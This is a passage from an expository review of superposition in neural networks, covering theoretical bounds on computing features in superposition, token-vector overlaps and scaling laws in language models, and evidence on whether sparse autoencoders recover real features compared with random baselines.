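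So the inner product between one feature's direction and another feature's readout vector must be small. But this construction needs long vectors. When the feature vectors are scaled to length 1, the readout vectors have length 10 and can magnify noise in the activation vector up to tenfold. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout vector must nearly line up with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

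### Computing new features

A layer may hold an exponential number of readable features, but a following layer with d neurons takes only d readings, so it has to combine many features in the same neurons to compute with them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study the simplest such task. The features are either 0 or 1, and the network must compute M new features. Each new feature is the AND of two existing ones, so it is 1 only if both are 1. The existing features share dimensions with one another, as do the new ones.

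They prove, by counting parameter settings, that a network with a fixed number of layers needs a width of order √(M log M) to be able to compute any given list of M ANDs. The same M ANDs can appear in M! different orders, and the order matters because later layers depend on which output represents which AND. Each order is therefore a different function and needs its own parameter setting. Distinguishing M! settings takes log₂(M!) bits, which is of order M log M. A d × d weight matrix with a fixed number of bits per parameter holds only on the order of d² bits, so M can be at most of order d²/log d.

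For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 268 million bits, enough to distinguish the possible orderings of at most about 12 million ANDs. In contrast, 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps of up to 0.2 between any two. Doubling the width squares the number of directions that random drawing guarantees, but only about quadruples the limit on ANDs.

The argument assumes nothing about activation functions or connections, and it allows for errors. Adler and Shavit test the network on M inputs, in each of which exactly one of the M pairs is active. A network that gets a fixed share of these wrong, below one half, still needs on the order of M log M bits. The proof uses a large set of functions, any two of which differ on enough inputs that one can identify the intended function despite the errors, as with an error-correcting code. If the order of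 the outputs doesn't matter, the proven bound with errors is weaker, on the order of M bits, but it still limits M to order d².

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with a width of order √M log M, when at most two input features are active. Its main technique assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and sends both of its inputs there. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, those neurons give 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The random sets overlap, which causes weak false activations. The network shrinks these by averaging over each set, then applies thresholds to restore exact zeros and ones, so errors don't build up when such blocks are chained. An input that appears in many ANDs would activate too many neurons, so the network handles such inputs by other methods. In later work, they found the main technique in small networks trained in the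 usual way.

The construction's width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log N, where k is the number of active features. For ten active features, k2ᵏ is over 10,000. The lower bound does not rule out slower growth.

A network far smaller than the lower bound can compute some individual functions. For example, a layer can pass on exponentially many features unchanged by copying its activation vector. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list, depending on how its parameters are set. A trained language model is a single function, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest applying it to the architecture before training, which must be able to learn different functions from different data, but they leave the proof to future work.

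### All the pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a seemingly contradictory result, in which a single layer computes the ANDs of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair approximates their AND. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but few of the neurons connect to another active feature, so the error in the average is small.

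If each input feature has its own coordinate, the width needed grows only as a power of log N, but the power is large. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log₂⁸ N is about 25 billion for a million features, while one neuron per pair would take 500 billion. If the input features share dimensions, each neuron also picks up their interference, and the width grows roughly as √N according to the theorem by Hänni and colleagues, or as N^(2/3) according to their abstract. Adler and Shavit's lower bound for this many ANDs, if one may choose their order, is greater than N.

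The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs, which is a fixed list, so their weights don't have to record which ANDs to compute or in what order. That information is in the readout vectors, which they choose separately for each pair and don't count towards the width. Adler and Shavit fix the readout in advance, so their network has to put each AND in the position that the readout uses. Shi and colleagues add that the difference doesn't come from one readout being approximate and the other exact, since applying a threshold makes a reading with an error below ½ exact.

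Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout for a given pair adds the activations of the neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Being able to read an AND off a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

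Later layers can use the new features only if the errors stay small. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that a threshold can separate, but with so little margin that no single layer can make their AND separable. For deeper computations, they alternate AND layers with layers that correct errors. For a fixed number of active features, a network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. They estimate informally that a layer can both store and compute with around d² features, close to Adler and Shavit's limit. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still gives these bounds for reading and computing.

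## Do trained language models use this room?

To show that a trained language model uses superposition, researchers would need to find more features than dimensions, in overlapping directions, and recover each feature from the activation vector to a stated accuracy. They would also need to show that the network uses these features. A successful readout is not enough to show this, as the random-weight layers of Hänni and colleagues demonstrated.

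### The output layer

The output layer is the easiest place to check, because we know what its vectors represent. A language model's vocabulary is a set of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final activation vector with one vector per token, then converts these scores into probabilities. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, far more than d, so the token vectors the model uses to produce its output cannot all be orthogonal.

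Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every token vector to length 1 and computed the cosine of every pair, over a billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but they didn't fit a line because the data were so noisy.

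An average squared overlap near 1/d rules out heavy clustering, but it doesn't show whether the vectors are carefully packed or random. Random unit vectors already average 1/d, and the calculation behind the Welch bound shows that no arrangement of 50,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions can average more than about 1.5% below that.

The loss gives a sharper test. Liu and colleagues modified the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to control superposition, using a term in the training rule. The term either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes their lengths towards 1. If it shrinks them, the model keeps roughly the d most frequent features, and its loss depends on how common the dropped ones are. If it pushes their lengths towards 1, the model stores every feature. The loss then comes mainly from squared overlaps between the vectors and falls as 1/d, unless the feature frequencies fall off very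 steeply.

Token frequencies fall off roughly as 1/rank. With 50,000 features of that kind, doubling d from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut the toy model's loss by about 18% if it dropped the rarest features, and by half if it stored them all with overlaps. For the language models, Liu and colleagues fitted

L = C/d^α + L₀

to the losses on four text collections. L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, because some of the text is unpredictable at any width. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models from published figures. Both are much closer to the 1 expected from overlaps than to the slow decline expected from dropped tokens.

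However, wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate. They also treat tokens as the features and measure overlaps only in the output layer, whereas features such as "is written in French" would be directions in the intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues therefore take the fit as support for one interpretation of the output layer, not as an explanation of the loss throughout the network.

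The output layer is also a special case. Its designers chose the vocabulary and the width, so the crowding isn't a result of training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition because no token vector has length zero. But a zero vector wouldn't remove a token from the output, because the token would still get a score of 0, which could be higher than the scores of many other tokens. They themselves suggest that computing probabilities from these scores favours nonzero vectors. Picking out a single token also takes very few dimensions. If all token vectors have the same length and the activation vector points along one of them, that token gets the highest score however close the others are, so two dimensions would be enough.

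Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, uses scaling laws to argue that superposition within layers can't fully explain how models represent features. Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter of the layers. Experiments suggest that they would perform about equally well, so Katta assumes that they learn the same features. The wider model has half as many neurons in total, so it must fit twice as many features per neuron. According to Katta, its features would then have to be sparser, which is impossible because sparsity is a property of the data. This last step assumes that every model reaches the compressed-sensing limit on features per neuron. If the narrower model is below the limit, the wider one can hold twice as many features per neuron at the same sparsity.

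### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which features the intermediate layers represent. Researchers often look for them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activation vectors as sparse sums of learned directions. An encoder computes a value for each direction, usually with a linear map followed by a ReLU. A decoder multiplies each direction by its value and adds the results. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty that pushes most of the values to zero. The method assumes that activation vectors are sparse sums of directions, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that they are.

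The best-known results come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance. One direction responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

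Templeton and colleagues also changed the values of some directions while the model was running, including directions related to deception and sycophancy. The output changed in ways that fitted their descriptions of the directions. This is much better evidence than a readable label that the model uses a direction. But they tested only some of the millions of directions in the dictionary, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computation.

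### How well random directions do

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the underlying features, even when superposition is certain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. In a version where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. The test is demanding, because interference on a single linear reading would typically be around 0.45, nearly half the size of a true value.

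Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 73,728 directions, with about 160 active at once. They compared ordinary training with two variants, one that fixed the decoder's directions at random starting values and one that let each direction move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The table gives the scores for one widely used type of autoencoder.

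| Measure | Fully trained | Cosine with random start at least 0.8 | Fixed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Predicting a concept from one direction's value | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

A language model also described each of 200 directions, and a second model used each description to predict which texts would activate that direction. The second model's accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions could move a little.

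The packing fact helps explain why random directions do this well. For any vector in 2,304 dimensions, even pure noise, the 160 most overlapping directions out of 73,728 random ones have an average overlap of only about 0.065. Yet adding these 160 directions with equal weights reproduces roughly 40% of the vector's squared length. A dictionary this large can therefore explain a good deal of variance without containing a single feature direction. The measured 43% is close to this estimate, although real activation vectors aren't spread evenly over all dimensions as the estimate assumes.

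The version with slightly movable directions is a weak baseline because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. In both versions the encoder also trains freely, so it could learn to detect real features even if the decoder's directions are random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random instead, the score for predicting a concept fell only to 0.64, but random guessing scores 0.50 on this test.

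The paper's main comparison takes the best baseline separately for each measure, which makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. Across all the models and layers tested, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

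Other work supports that criticism. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in many settings, autoencoders score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. Chanin audited the standard benchmark suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two of its measures unfit for use.

I know of no direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues, but some results point the other way.

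Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on a known circuit, in which a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The length of training also matters. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stops improving early, when the directions from separate training runs still agree no better than random ones. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. An autoencoder whose directions look random when reconstruction levels off may therefore still be learning.

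Agreement between autoencoder training runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones better than readable descriptions do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialized one. Descriptions of the directions could score highly for both models, but the random model's directions did not reappear when the autoencoder was trained from a different random seed.

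### Counting directions is not counting features

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet came from the same layer of the model, but they had 1, 4 and 34 million directions because the researchers chose those sizes. About 2% of the directions in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. This leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live directions, so even the live count depends heavily on the size chosen.

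An autoencoder may also split one feature of the network into several directions, or miss rare features, as in the artificial data. Retraining the autoencoder also changes the directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* follows autoencoders on GPT-2 trained with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of directions that reliably reappeared across runs kept growing, but the share that almost never reappeared levelled off above zero. Pooling the directions from several runs would therefore increase the count even though the network is the same.

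### Polysemantic neurons without crowding

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses this room either, because random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when there is room for all of them. For example, if 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share a neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that training with noise or with a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep such features on the same neuron.

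Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. It can occur alongside superposition, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained network. Recovering more than d features would show superposition, whatever makes the neurons polysemantic.

### Features that are not random directions

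Overlap can help when features tend to occur together, although the packing argument treats all overlap as harmful. Suppose two features have equal variance and correlation ρ, and a network stores their sum in one dimension, h = z₁ + z₂. The best linear readout then explains a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of each. For independent features this is one half, the same as for the opposed pair in the toy model. At ρ = 0.8 it is 90%, for a total of 1.8 if each feature has variance 1. Using the dimension for the first feature alone would explain all of that feature and ρ² = 64% of the other, for a total of 1.64. Sharing a direction completely is better here than dropping one of the features, even without a nonlinearity.

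This suggests that related features should have overlapping directions, unlike in a random packing. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles of feature directions, as Shi and colleagues report. Elhage and colleagues instead found regular shapes when the features were independent.

Some features don't fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues for concepts that span several dimensions in language models, and Gurnee and colleagues for quantities that vary along curved manifolds. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Neighbouring days overlap by 0.62, which would be a poor packing, but here the overlap records which days are close together. One could count this as seven features in two dimensions, and hence superposition, or as a single feature that needs two dimensions.

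Representing a quantity such as a count along a curve can be useful because a linear readout can then peak at a value in the middle. Along a straight line, the readout can only rise or fall steadily. But a sparse autoencoder may cover such a curve with many separate directions. On a circle, every point is within 6 degrees of one of 30 evenly spaced directions, so rebuilding each point from its nearest direction loses at most about 1% of the squared length. The autoencoder would then use 30 directions for one two-dimensional feature.

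### A hypothesis, not an established fact

In their review of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They point out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and that dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. They also regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law.

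The same review also presents the evidence in favour. Dictionary methods have extracted millions of directions, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing some of them alters the model's behaviour. Defenders can also answer the objection that some features are curved or multidimensional. As Shi and colleagues note, a claim about particular linear features requires only those features to be linear. Superposition would still require more than d of them, and the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder can't establish that.
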